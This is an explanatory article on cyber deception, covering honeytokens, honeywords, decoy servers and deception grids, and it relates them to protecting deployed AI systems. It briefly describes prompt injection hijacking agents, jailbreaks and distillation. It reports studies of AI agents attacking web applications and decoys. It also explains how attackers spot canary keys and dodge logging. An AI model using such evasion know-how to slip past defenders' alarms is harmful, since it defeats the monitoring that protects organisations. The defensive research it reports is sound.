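# Cyber deception and its lessons for protecting deployed AI systems

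## What cyber deception is and what it is meant to achieve

Cyber deception means planting false assets or information in a computer system so that intruders reveal themselves or act on false beliefs. A false asset can be as small as an invented password in a text file or as large as a network of machines that nobody uses. Defenders have tried these tricks on human intruders since the 1980s. More recently, they have tried them on AI attackers and begun to ask how deception might help protect AI systems.

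*Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) describes deception as influencing what attackers believe before they act, so that they act in ways that suit the defender. Most other computer security deals with attackers' actions, as when a firewall blocks a connection or a patch closes a hole. Almeshekah and Spafford also warn against making deception the primary defence. Hardening makes a system more difficult to break into by removing its real weaknesses, which a decoy leaves in place.

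### One intrusion, five devices

Suppose an intruder looking for payroll data has tricked an engineering firm's chief financial officer into revealing a password and can now read the officer's email. One message, apparently from the help desk, gives the address of a finance server, a login and a password. The firm's security team wrote that message as bait. It is a *breadcrumb*, a hint planted on a real machine to lead an intruder to a decoy. The login inside it is a *honeytoken*, a piece of fake data (a password, a key, a file) that raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. Some honeytokens, called *canary credentials*, are logins or access keys for a service that itself reports any attempt to use them.

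The intruder connects to the finance server, which is a *honeypot*, or decoy host. The machine has no real use, and the team set it up to be attacked and watched. The first connection sets off an alarm, and using the planted password sets off another. Because the team put a different password in each executive's mailbox, it now knows whose mail the intruder has been reading. The server holds folders of invented salaries and budgets, and the folders the intruder copies show what information they wanted.

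Next the intruder scans the network for other machines. Many of the addresses that answer have no real machine behind them, only a *tarpit*, a service that wastes the client's time by answering as slowly or for as long as it can. The scanning program hangs on one connection after another. Meanwhile an analyst has seen the first alarm and disables the stolen account. If the firm manages its decoy hosts, breadcrumbs and honeytokens centrally and has spread them across the whole network, it has a *deception grid*.

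The planted email comes from a 2003 article by the security researcher Lance Spitzner on Symantec's site. The tarpit works like LaBrea, a program that takes over unused network addresses and leaves the machine at the other end stuck, as Liston describes in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*. Spitzner bases the alarms on the fact that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so any contact deserves suspicion and the defender needs no elaborate rules to separate good traffic from bad.

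The story could also have gone worse for the firm. An intruder may notice small differences between a decoy and a real system (*fingerprinting*) and avoid the decoy. A bookkeeper may open the fake server by accident (a *benign touch*) and cause a false alarm. How convincing a honeypot is depends largely on how much of it is real. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a range from low-interaction honeypots, which simulate a few services and pose little risk, to high-interaction ones, which are generally real systems and cost more to run. An intruder who takes over a real system can also use it to attack somebody else.

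### From invented files to commercial grids

The best-known early case began in August 1986 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory found an intruder and chose to watch him instead of shutting him out. Over ten months the staff saw him attack about 450 computers, many of them military, and get into more than 30. Telephone technicians traced him to a city in West Germany but could get no closer, because he seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes. To keep him connected longer, Stoll and his colleagues wrote fake memos in bureaucratic jargon about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. They added form letters from a secretary who did not exist and set alarms on all the files. The intruder read them for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time to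 complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the imaginary secretary asking for documents.

One set of files had thus raised an alarm, kept the intruder on the system and exposed a contact nobody knew of. The files played no part in the original discovery, which happened because the intruder had created an account without a billing address, leaving an accounting program unable to balance the books.

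Fred Cohen, a computer security researcher, turned the idea into software that anyone could download. The program, announced in *The Deception ToolKit* (Cohen, 1998), makes a computer appear to have many widely known vulnerabilities. An attacker who tries one may receive what looks like a password file and waste hours cracking it. Cohen predicted that attackers would need a hundred times the effort to break in if many people ran the toolkit, but he offered no measurements to support that figure.

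The Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that started as a mailing list in April 1999, had a different purpose. Its members put networks on the internet for strangers to hack so that they could study the attackers. According to the Honeynet Project's *What the Project is all about* (2003), the fastest compromise by hand took 15 minutes and the fastest by a worm, a program that spreads by itself, took 92 seconds. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word "honeytoken" on a mailing list in February 2003, and Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, passed it on the same day to a list devoted to honeypots. Spitzner's article that July made the term common. He acknowledged that the practice was older than the name, and mentioned map-makers said to have drawn fake towns to catch rivals who copied their maps.

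Companies began selling the whole assortment as a product in the 2010s. TrapX (2015) marketed DeceptionGrid, which automatically placed camouflaged traps among a customer's real machines. Illusive, founded in 2014, seeded customers' networks with decoys and fake credentials. It raised more than $54 million, according to a news article republished by Proofpoint (2022), which was about to buy Illusive. By then larger security firms were buying the specialists. SentinelOne paid just over $600 million for Attivo Networks in 2022. Forrester's *SentinelOne Secures Identity First, Deception Second, In Attivo Acquisition* (2022) judged that the purchase was mainly for Attivo's protection of user identities, and that deception had never succeeded as a business of its own. That judgement concerns what customers would pay for separately, not whether the decoys worked.

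### Five aims, and what would show each

Almeshekah and Spafford make choosing a goal the first step in planning a deception, and note that defenders often skip it. They also cite an older list of signs that a deception has succeeded: the target acts at the wrong time or place, wastes resources, or either delays acting or stops altogether. The last item combines delaying an attack with preventing it, which are different results for a defender and require different evidence.

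**Deterrence** means that attackers stay away or give up. To demonstrate it, someone would have to compare the number of attacks begun and abandoned at organisations known to use decoys with the numbers at similar organisations that do not. This is difficult because an attacker who stays away leaves no log entry. Deterrence also requires publicity. Cohen reserved a numbered network port, 507, on which a computer would announce that it was running a deception defence, and expected that in time the announcement alone would turn many attackers away. He added that some defenders would leave the announcement switched off, so attackers could not assume that a computer without it had no deception defence. In a British government trial, 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise their use of deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Attackers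 who are deterred may also attack another organisation instead, which Cohen expected to happen while only a few sites used his toolkit.

**Detection** means that an alarm reaches someone who acts on it, so an alarm in an unread log does not count. Defenders can measure detection by the time between the break-in and the first response, the number of intrusions that set off no alarm, and the number of benign touches. Stoll's alarms dialled a pocket pager, and he reports that if the intruder appeared at four in the morning, he was out of bed, logged in and talking to the FBI by two minutes past.

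**Delay** means that the attacker reaches the goal later. A clock measures it, but researchers handle the clock in different ways. *Perry* (2025), which presents a system for running deception experiments, records the maximum time for any attacker who fails. An average computed this way mixes attackers who took longer with attackers who never arrived. *AgentSnare* (2026), a study of decoys against AI attackers, does without the clock and counts actions:

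Delay = (actions aimed at the decoy) / (all actions in the run)

The score is the share of an attacker's actions that are aimed at the decoy, so an attacker that aims 60 of its 100 actions there scores 0.6. Whether this delayed the attacker in reaching the real target depends on what it would otherwise have done with those 60 actions, since some might have gone into dead ends anyway.

**Diversion** means that the attacker goes to the wrong target, and a defender must watch both targets to detect it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested diversion in web applications. The defence planted lures in each application and, once a visitor touched one, sent the visitor's later actions to an isolated copy. A grading program then checked the original and, in tests against an attack framework called ARTEX, the copy as well. In about half of ARTEX's runs against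 the defended applications, the attack succeeded on the copy while the original stayed intact. If the program had checked only the original, these runs would have looked the same as failed attacks.

**Intelligence** is what the defender learns about attackers: their tools, habits and purposes. Gathering it was the Honeynet Project's sole purpose. Its value is hard to measure because recordings don't protect anyone on their own. The best evidence would be a change that someone made to a real defence because of something they saw in a decoy. Bridges and colleagues add that turning the recordings into usable information has to cost the defender less than the information is worth.

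Decoys meant to delay or divert an attacker should also be judged against what they demand of the defender. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes dividing the attacker's diverted or delayed effort by the defender's resources and risks. The defender can measure the denominator exactly, down to electricity and analysts' minutes, but can only infer the numerator from the attacker's behaviour. The paper therefore recommends using the ratio to compare designs, but not as an exact measure of a decoy's value.

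### Why the comparison group matters

Attacks often fail for reasons unrelated to decoys, such as the attacker picking the wrong method, running out of time, or mistyping. An attack that fails in a network full of decoys might therefore have failed without them. Only a comparison with similar attacks on a similar network without decoys can show whether the decoys made a difference.

An experiment by Roh and colleagues shows how much a defence's effect can be overstated without an undefended comparison. They set an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to attack 40 web applications, each with a serious known vulnerability that was not described to the model. The model compromised 26 applications without the defence and 5 with it, so the defence reduced the number compromised by 21. The defended result alone would suggest a reduction of 35, because it doesn't show that 14 applications survived without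 any defence. The reduction is the combined effect of the lures and the rerouting, since the comparison changed both at once.

Early evidence about human attackers lacked a control group. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a government researcher, followed three professional attackers through four exercises on a working network, and most of their attacks in the first exercise hit decoys. Ferguson-Walter (2022), *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, lists the missing control group among the study's weaknesses, along with the small number of participants and the chance that they learned from one exercise to the next. Her next experiment, the Tularosa study, assigned more than 130 professionals to four groups, with or without decoys and with or without a warning.

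Even a proper comparison holds only for the attackers and networks it tested. *Perry* compared two arrangements of decoys in simulated networks modelled on two American companies that had suffered serious intrusions. In the network based on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel carrier, one arrangement delayed an attacker 18% more on average than the other. In the network based on Equifax, a credit bureau, the two arrangements did equally well, and an attacker who already knew the network avoided the decoys.

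### What there is to protect in a deployed AI system

A company that runs a large AI model has to guard much the same things as any other company, plus a few of its own. The *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the owner's safeguards. *Credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, give access to everything else. Attackers also have reason to steal time on the *computing clusters*, the large groups of specialised chips that train and run the model, and someone who controls the clusters may be able to tamper with the model or read the weights.

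Another asset is the *agent*, a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after reading the result of the last one. An organisation may let an agent read mail, change code or make payments, and anyone who gains control of it gains those permissions. The last asset is the model's answers. They can contain help that the developer does not want to give, and a competitor can collect them in bulk to train its own model.

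Outside intruders are the familiar threat, and Bridges and colleagues divide them into scripted programs, AI agents and humans. AI agents have become a practical concern. Roh and colleagues report that ARTEX, which coordinates several AI agents in an attack, was released as free software in July 2026, and that criminals and spies were using it by late August.

Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have valid access, so access controls do little to stop them. Spitzner saw honeytokens chiefly as a remedy for this problem. In his example, a hospital adds a record for a non-existent patient named John F. Kennedy to its database. A nurse may open thousands of real records for work but has no good reason to open that one.

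A hijacked agent resembles an insider because its logins are genuine. In *prompt injection*, the usual way to hijack an agent, an attacker writes text to change what a language model does and places it where the model will read it, such as in a web page or an email. The agent may then use permissions that its owner granted for ordinary work to send private files to a stranger.

The remaining adversaries don't need to break in, because they can use the same public service as everyone else. Some write *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a model to produce answers its developer trained it to refuse. Others collect millions of answers to train their own model, a technique called *distillation*, which is sometimes done without permission. Both groups may never encounter a decoy server or a fake password on the company's network, so a trap meant for them has to be in the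 service itself or in the answers it returns.

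## Honeytokens: how a planted secret raises an alarm

Canary credentials are especially easy honeytokens to run because the defender doesn't have to watch the file that holds them. Many defenders use access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A program with a working key can act in the owner's account, so thieves look for these keys. AWS traces about 66% of the security incidents on its platform to leaked keys, according to *Sweet Deception* (2025), a conference talk abstract from fwd:cloudsec.

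### One key, from creation to alert

In April 2025 an intruder stole a fake AWS key from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The key came from Thinkst, a security firm. Thinkst's *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains that Amazon accepts such keys as valid, but they belong to an account that Thinkst controls and carry no permissions. A thief who tries to use one gets no access and sets off an alarm.

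Grafana Labs hosts its code on GitHub, and it planted its fake keys in the store there from which automated jobs fetch their passwords. One key covered the whole organisation, and individual repositories (the separate projects) had their own. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), the theft happened because a faulty setting let one of these jobs run an outsider's code in a trusted environment, and that code exposed the credentials there.

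The intruder now had to find out which of the stolen credentials worked. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the intruder ran TruffleHog, a free program that finds and tests credentials. TruffleHog sent Amazon a request to identify the owner of the planted key, which works even for a key with no permissions. Amazon recorded the request in CloudTrail, its activity log. Thinkst was monitoring the log and sent an alert to Grafana Labs' chat channel. It was a Saturday, but some of the company's engineers were awake in other time zones, and the company says they contained the intrusion within minutes. The intruder changed no code and reached no production systems.

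Grafana Labs believes it would have noticed the attack later without the tokens. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement of a single case.

### What the alert contains

CloudTrail entries give the time of the request, the network address it came from, the function requested and some details of the calling program. They don't show where the thief found the key, so defenders plant a different key in each place and record which went where, as with the passwords in the executives' mailboxes. Grafana Labs' organisation-wide key would flag a breach of any repository, and the separate keys would identify which one.

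Labels can be very precise. Tracebit, another seller of canaries, released a free tool in 2026 that plants new canary keys at the start of each automated build. *AI-powered Honeypots, GitHub Action Canaries, Microsoft's Agentic Security Scanner*, an issue of the tl;dr sec newsletter, reports that the tool's alerts identify the repository, the job, the version of the code and the run. Planted keys can also reveal breaches of other companies' systems. Atlassian, a software company that built its own honeytoken system, suggests storing a fake key with an outside supplier under a tempting name. If someone uses the key, the supplier has probably had a breach. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* reports that canary keys exposed the breach of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests other companies' software.

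An alert shows when a key was used, which may be long after it was stolen. If the key has been on a laptop for two years, the thief could have copied it at any point in that time. Tracebit points out that AWS also issues temporary keys, which expire within 36 hours. If a thief uses one of these, investigators only need to examine the 36 hours before the alert, but a thief who waits until the key expires won't trigger an alert. Defenders who regularly replace permanent keys get some of both advantages, a shorter period to investigate and more time to catch a thief who waits.

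The network address may belong to a VPN, a relay that hides the user's own address. The alert also doesn't list what else the thief took. Grafana Labs took 16 days to finish its investigation, checking every code change in its repositories from before and after the break-in. The intruder had deleted some traces of the attack and obtained secrets from five public repositories.

### Files that raise an alarm when someone opens them

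A canary credential raises no alarm when a thief only reads it. Decoy files can give an earlier warning. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, suggests documents with names such as "budget-final.docx" that contact an alerting service when someone opens them. They send no alert if the thief opens them on a computer that can't reach the service.

The alternative is to monitor access to the file itself. *Koney* (2025) presents software that does this in Kubernetes, a system for running programs in isolated packages called containers. The defender specifies a path and some contents, such as a fake service password in the folder where real ones belong. The software places the file and monitors attempts to access it. This can detect a thief who reads the password but never uses it, though backup programs and virus scanners also read files and may need exemptions.

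Decoy files also show what strangers are interested in. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers put invented company files in publicly readable cloud storage. They recorded 6,567 network addresses and saw attempted downloads from just over 700 of them. The most popular file, a fake client list, was downloaded 160 times from 88 addresses. Visitors from more than 100 addresses uploaded files. Four distinct files contained malicious material, and two contained a warning to the owner that the storage was public. Contact with a decoy is therefore suspicious but not always hostile, at least on the open internet.

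### Fake passwords for real accounts

Thieves who steal a website's password file can use it to log in as real customers. Sites normally store a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so a thief has to guess passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches. Modern hardware makes this practical for many accounts. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed a way to detect the theft when the thief tries to log in.

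For each account, the site stores hashes of k passwords, one chosen by the user and the rest, called *honeywords*, generated by software. Juels and Rivest recommend k = 20. When someone logs in, the site checks whether the password matches any of the stored hashes and, if so, sends the position of the match to the *honeychecker*, a separate, well-protected server that stores the position of each user's real password. If the positions differ, somebody has typed a honeyword and the honeychecker raises an alarm. The site can then block the login, lock the account or let the visitor into a honeypot. A thief who steals only the honeychecker's records gets a list of positions and no passwords.

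Suppose the thief has cracked all 20 hashes for an account and cannot tell the real password from the fakes. A first guess is right with probability 1/k, so the chance of catching the thief is:

1 − 1/k = 1 − 1/20 = 95%

Juels and Rivest call a method of inventing honeywords *ε-flat* if ε is the highest success rate any thief can achieve on that first guess. The ideal for 20 passwords is ε = 0.05. They argue that a method with a much higher ε could still be useful, because thieves usually want many accounts. If each login had an independent 25% chance of setting off an alarm, a thief who tried ten accounts would set off at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). They add that the risk might deter some attackers, but offer no evidence.

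The original methods of inventing honeywords were far from flat, meaning that attackers could pick out the real password much more often than by chance. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested four of these methods on 104 million real passwords from ten leaks, with 19 honeywords per account. A basic attacker who relied on how common each password was picked the real one on the first guess 29% to 33% of the time. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised this to between 34% and 49%. Attackers who also knew personal details, such as the user's name and birthday, succeeded 57% to 68% of the time.

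The weakness came from making fakes by replacing characters at random. If the real password is "bound007", random digits produce decoys such as "bound352", and a person can tell which one the user chose on purpose. A birth year reveals the real password in the same way. Wang, Cheng and colleagues concluded that random replacement can never make the fakes as probable as the original.

In one of several replies, *How to Attack and Generate Honeywords*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022) built honeywords from models of real passwords combined with the user's personal details. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, put the success rate of the best-equipped attacker against this method at 8.7%, close to the ideal of 5%. Their table also lists higher success rates for weaker attackers, up to 20%, which is hard to believe, though they describe those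 figures as estimates.

Reti, Becker and colleagues, in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024), asked general-purpose language models to invent honeytokens. These included honeywords, which are decoy passwords stored alongside the real one. With honeywords from GPT-3.5, an attacker picked the real password 15% of the time, about half the rate for the original methods. *When AI Defeats Password Deception!* (2024) had to adjust its procedure because a GPT model refused to produce variations on passwords such as "p@ssword".

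*Bernoulli honeywords* (Ke Coby Wang and Reiter, 2022) proposes making every possible password a honeyword with the same small probability, independently of the others, instead of trying to imitate the user. The defender can then set the rate of false alarms by choosing that probability.

These replies mostly assume that the thief hasn't seen the user's passwords for other sites. Billions of such passwords are in circulation, and people reuse them. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023) tested 22 ways of generating honeywords against a thief who had the user's other passwords. They used a collection of leaked passwords in which 48.5% of users had reused one. With 19 honeywords per account, the best method let the thief in without an alarm 54% of the time, and a method based on GPT-3 did so 58% of the time.

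Making the fakes more similar to the real password helps against this thief but also makes it easier for outsiders to cause false alarms. Someone who knows a user's real password, perhaps because it is their own account, can guess the fakes and trigger a breach alarm. Against the best method for catching thieves, such a person succeeded about 89% of the time when allowed 1,000 attempts. Methods that kept false alarms near zero missed more than 81% of thefts. Increasing the number of honeywords to 99 reduced the best method's misses, but only to 47% of thefts, and it made false alarms easier to trigger.

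These results also weaken the argument that a thief who wants many accounts will soon raise an alarm. In about 43% of accounts, one of the 20 stored passwords was identical to a password the same user had elsewhere. A thief who attacked only those accounts would almost never raise an alarm under most of the methods. Honeywords could still catch a thief who lacks the other leaks or who attacks more than those accounts. But according to Das and Kundu, no major login platform has adopted them. Common login systems offer no standard place to add a honeychecker, and a user's typo can match a honeyword that is too similar to the real password.

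### How many fakes an intruder is likely to try

Most intruders find a mixture of credentials belonging to different systems, and the number of fakes among them affects the odds. Let N be the number of credentials, d the number of fakes and s the number the intruder tries, chosen at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, s) possible selections, and C(N − d, s) of them contain only real credentials. The intruder avoids an alarm only by making one of those selections, so:

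Chance of an alarm = 1 − C(N − d, s) / C(N, s)

Honeywords are the special case in which an intruder has k passwords, k − 1 of them fake, and tries one. The formula then gives 1 − 1/k, as before.

If an intruder finds 50 credentials, 5 of them fake, and tries 10 at random, the probability that all 10 are real is (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 0.31. The chance of an alarm is therefore about 69%, even though only one credential in ten is fake.

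The calculation assumes that the intruder can't tell which credentials are fake. An intruder who recognises some will discard them and choose 10 from the rest:

| Fakes recognised | Credentials left | Fakes left | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 69% |
| 2 | 48 | 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 46 | 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

Fakes from the same source often share the same flaw, so in practice an intruder may recognise all of them or none, and planting more doesn't help. The difference is greater with a program like TruffleHog, which can test everything it finds, so s equals N. A single unrecognised fake then guarantees an attempted use, which even a thousand recognised fakes would not produce.

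Intruders don't choose keys at random and may go straight for an administrator's, so defenders have a reason to make fakes attractive and put them where intruders look first. Tracebit warns against both hiding fake keys where nobody will find them and leaving them where people find them constantly.

### Why a honeytoken's alarms are worth reading

Ordinary intrusion detectors examine all the activity on a network and try to pick out the hostile part. Consider a detector that catches 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on only 1% of innocent ones. Suppose it examines a million events, of which 10 are hostile. It will catch 9.9 of the 10 on average. It will also raise an alarm on 1% of the other 999,990 events, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

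9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

An analyst would have to read roughly a thousand alerts to find one attack. This is because the *base rate*, the proportion of events that are hostile, is so low that even a small error rate on innocent events produces far more alarms than the attacks do. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A honeytoken avoids this because almost no innocent events involve it, however many occur. Suppose a token catches only 3 of the 10 hostile events and two curious employees also set it off. Three of the five alerts, or 60%, are then real, even though the token misses far more attacks than the detector does. Honeytokens therefore work better alongside other detectors than as a replacement for them.

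A honeytoken's alarm is reliable only if people and programs rarely touch the token for innocent reasons. A few Grafana Labs employees set off tokens while poking around before the company announced them, and the security team resolved the alerts by asking the employees why. Announcing the tokens reduces such false alarms but may warn a dishonest employee. Tracebit advises against making a fake key the default on an engineer's computer, where ordinary work could trigger it, but thinks one on a chief executive's machine could provide a very strong signal. Zeltser considers web links the tokens most prone to false alarms, because people click on them and automated programs fetch any address they find.

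Tokens on public websites lose most of the advantage. Scanning programs constantly search public code for keys, and Grafana Labs recommends using few tokens there to avoid wearing out the people who read the alerts. An attacker who can guess a token may also set it off on purpose, the same false-alarm problem that Huang and colleagues found in honeywords.

### How fast thieves try what they find

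Thieves have good reason to test keys, because many leaked ones work. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services exposed on the web. Another search found 768 working AWS keys, according to TNW's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Amazon restricts keys it knows have leaked, but by one specialist's reading of the restrictions, reported by TNW, a thief could still switch off CloudTrail logging on the victim's account.

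CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports the fastest recent response to planted keys. For five days in May 2026, researchers left AWS canary keys on a decoy deployment made to look like a company's AI systems. Six independent operators collected keys, and most of the keys were tested against AWS in under 90 seconds. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment in which working keys left in public places drew the first unauthorised attempts within minutes. Passwords for ordinary accounts attract attackers too. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center uploaded a student project to GitHub with an email password in the code and soon saw strangers trying to log in.

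These measurements cover keys left in the open, where automated collectors compete for them. A thief who takes a key from a private network may keep it for months or sell it. Password files can stay in criminal hands for years before anyone notices. Wang, Cheng and colleagues cite Dropbox, which lost the details of 68 million accounts in 2012 and asked users to change their passwords four years later. The evidence that canaries give early warning is therefore strongest for thieves who test what they steal immediately, as Grafana Labs' intruder did.

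### How honeytokens fail

Attackers can recognise some honeytokens without using them. TruffleHog recognises the free version of Thinkst's AWS keys and skips the request to Amazon that would set off the alarm. Grafana Labs had switched to the paid version partly for this reason, and the switch may well have decided the outcome, since the free keys would not have raised an alarm. Tracebit explains that since October 2023 anyone can work out which AWS account issued a key from the key alone, and some tools compare that account with lists of known canary accounts. tl;dr sec lists other free tools that look for common canaries in documents and configuration files.

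Defenders can respond by issuing fake keys from their own account and making them resemble the real keys around them. For example, a permanent key looks odd on a laptop where all the others are temporary. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises earlier token generators for producing static fakes and tailors its own to the organisation that will plant them. A fake that passes today's tests may fail later ones, so Tracebit prioritises making keys easy to replace over perfecting any one design.

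A honeytoken also fails when a thief uses it and the service keeps no record. CloudTrail doesn't log every type of request. Thinkst acknowledged that a few unlogged requests had once returned enough information to expose a canary, so a careful thief could test a key without raising an alarm. In 2022, Thinkst added a second check based on an Amazon report that shows when each permanent key was last used. The report catches uses that the log misses, but a defender can generate it only once every four hours. It shows which service the thief contacted but not the thief's network address. Tracebit knows of no equivalent for temporary keys and doubts that Amazon will ever offer one.

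Even when a request is logged, the alert can arrive too late. Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, the instructions for Thinkst's free service, warns that Amazon's logging may delay an alert by 2 to 30 minutes. That delay would hardly matter with an intruder who spends weeks exploring, but some attacks are much faster. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that on 28 November 2025 an attacker with AI assistance found real test credentials in public cloud storage and gained full administrative control within eight minutes. If a canary key had been among those credentials and the attacker had tried it first, the alert could have arrived after two minutes, with time to act, or twenty minutes after the attacker had taken over.

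Finally, a person must read the alert and respond adequately. Thinkst's system groups repeated alerts from the same token until someone acknowledges the first, so a neglected alert can hide a second thief using the same key from another address. Grafana Labs sends its alerts to an on-call engineer, then to managers if nobody answers, and recommends deliberately setting off a few tokens to test the whole process.

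A prompt response can also be incomplete. In a separate breach in 2026, Grafana Labs detected suspicious activity and began replacing the access tokens that attackers might have stolen. teiss' *Grafana says missed GitHub token enabled repository breach* reports that the company missed one. The attackers used that token to keep their access, and Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* confirms that they downloaded the company's codebase.

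## Decoy machines and deception grids

A defender learns little from a honeytoken beyond the fact that someone has used it. A decoy machine, or honeypot, can hold an intruder's attention for longer. The intruder logs in, looks around, tries commands and perhaps installs a tool, while the defender records everything. The honeypot's level of interaction affects how much the defender learns, as well as the cost and risk of running it.

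### Low, medium and high interaction

A low-interaction honeypot is a small program that imitates the interface of a service. It might show the login prompt of SSH, the standard way to control a server remotely, and record every password visitors try, but never let them in. It takes few resources to run and contains almost nothing to break into, but it reveals little about what a visitor would have done after logging in.

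Medium-interaction honeypots let the visitor in. Cowrie, a popular free one, imitates the command line of a Linux server. Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, explain that its developers add only the commands that attackers use. In January 2018 Cowrie imitated 34 commands, some only in part. Anyone who tries other commands soon notices that something is wrong.

A defender who runs a high-interaction honeypot has to supply a real machine, fill it with plausible data, watch it and rebuild it after each break-in. Vetterl and Clayton note that many people can't accept the risk that an intruder will use the machine to flood other sites with traffic, spread malware or send spam.

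Blocking the honeypot's outgoing connections would prevent this, but it also reveals the decoy. Bridges and colleagues trace the problem to 2004 and Honeypot Hunter, a program for spammers who wanted to hide behind other people's machines. The program instructed each candidate machine to connect back to the spammer's own computer. If the machine reported success but no connection arrived, the program flagged it as a honeypot. Some botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, check in a similar way whether a new machine can attack others. To fool these checks, a defender has to let some traffic out, and that traffic may harm a third party.

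### How a grid covers a network

If a large network has only one decoy, an intruder may never come across it. A deception grid makes an encounter more likely by placing decoys at the network's unused addresses. One computer can answer for many of these addresses, posing as a different machine at each. Honeyd, a free program that Niels Provos presented in 2004, already worked this way.

The formula for fake credentials also applies to machines. If a network has r real machines and d decoys, and an intruder tries s of them at random, then:

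Chance of touching a decoy = 1 − C(r, s) / C(r + d, s)

With 200 real machines and 10 decoys, an intruder who tries five has a 22% chance of touching a decoy. With 50 decoys the chance rises to 68%. An intruder who scans every address is certain to touch one.

Careful intruders choose their next machine from what they find on the computer they already control, such as saved connections, scripts and old emails. Adding decoys at unused addresses does nothing to catch them, so the defender has to rely on breadcrumbs, which are planted clues that lead to decoys. Suppose every laptop holds four saved connections, one of which leads to a decoy, and the intruder picks one at random at each step. The chance of reaching a decoy is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, within three steps and about 76% within five. These chances fall if a breadcrumb looks out of place. For example, the decoy's name has to follow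 the company's naming scheme, and the saved account has to exist in the staff directory.

The defender manages all this from a central console, which places decoys and breadcrumbs, replaces them as the network changes, and collects the alarms. An analyst can then see which laptop's breadcrumb led to which decoy. The console holds a complete list of the traps, so an intruder who gets into it can avoid them all.

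When someone touches a decoy, the grid can automatically disconnect the machine they came from or disable the account they used. This is fast, but an attacker can cause damage by touching a decoy from a computer the company can't do without, so that the grid disconnects it. A defender who would rather learn about the intruder can leave the connection open and let them explore a high-interaction decoy.

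Legitimate programs such as inventory software and vulnerability scanners routinely contact every address on the network, including decoys, so the grid has to ignore these programs. An intruder who takes over one can then touch decoys without raising an alarm.

### Language models as the engine of a decoy

Developers hope that a language model can make a decoy as convincing as a real system without the risk of running an actual machine. The model imitates the machine's responses, so attackers have no real machine to hijack.

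Bridges and colleagues found that most designs had converged on the same arrangement. A filter receives each command first, gives stored answers to simple commands and known scanning programs, and passes the rest to the model with a description of the machine and the relevant history. Another component tracks changes, so that a file the visitor created five minutes ago is still there. The filter saves money as well as time. Guan and colleagues, one of the surveyed teams, found that ordinary attack traffic sent more requests than the model's provider would accept. Attackers could also run up the defender's bill on purpose.

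Early results were modest. Weber and colleagues had five computer science students judge more than 1,400 answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and concluded that only 52% were convincing. Guan and colleagues put several versions of their honeypot on the internet for three weeks. Excluding visitors who only scanned, sessions averaged 2.96 commands with Cowrie and 5.83 with the best language model. But scanning scripts made up 99.2% of activity, so the improvement applied to less than 1% of it.

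Bridges and colleagues doubt that this justifies the expense. For scripted programs, they suggest an ordinary decoy filled with files that a language model wrote in advance. For skilled human attackers, they recommend a real system, because a language model can fake the output of a download but can't fetch or run the program. They see AI agents as the right target for decoys run by a language model.

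In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested such decoys against attacking agents. Each decoy imitated the server side of one of 16 web applications, working from a technical description of its interface. The attackers included the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Each attacker had a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password, and could stop if it recognised a honeypot. For comparison, the researchers built simple decoys that answered by fixed rules.

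The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the decoys run by a language model and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. They recognised the model-run decoys in 24% of attacks on average, and an attack cost the attacker about 3.5 times as much as it cost the defender. These results suggest that the decoys can delay attackers, since the agents spent money and effort on targets they could never break into. It is less certain that the decoys help defenders learn more about attackers. Vero and colleagues use the number of requests as a proxy for what a defender can learn, but many failed variations on one attack may reveal little more than the first few.

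Slow answers were a weakness. The models took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds for a typical reply, and the agents repeatedly cited delays as evidence of a honeypot. They also noticed answers that contradicted earlier ones. Vero and colleagues tried to speed up the decoys with a faster model and with a store of old answers to reuse. They tested these versions against Gemini CLI, along with two decoys from Trapster, an existing honeypot framework:

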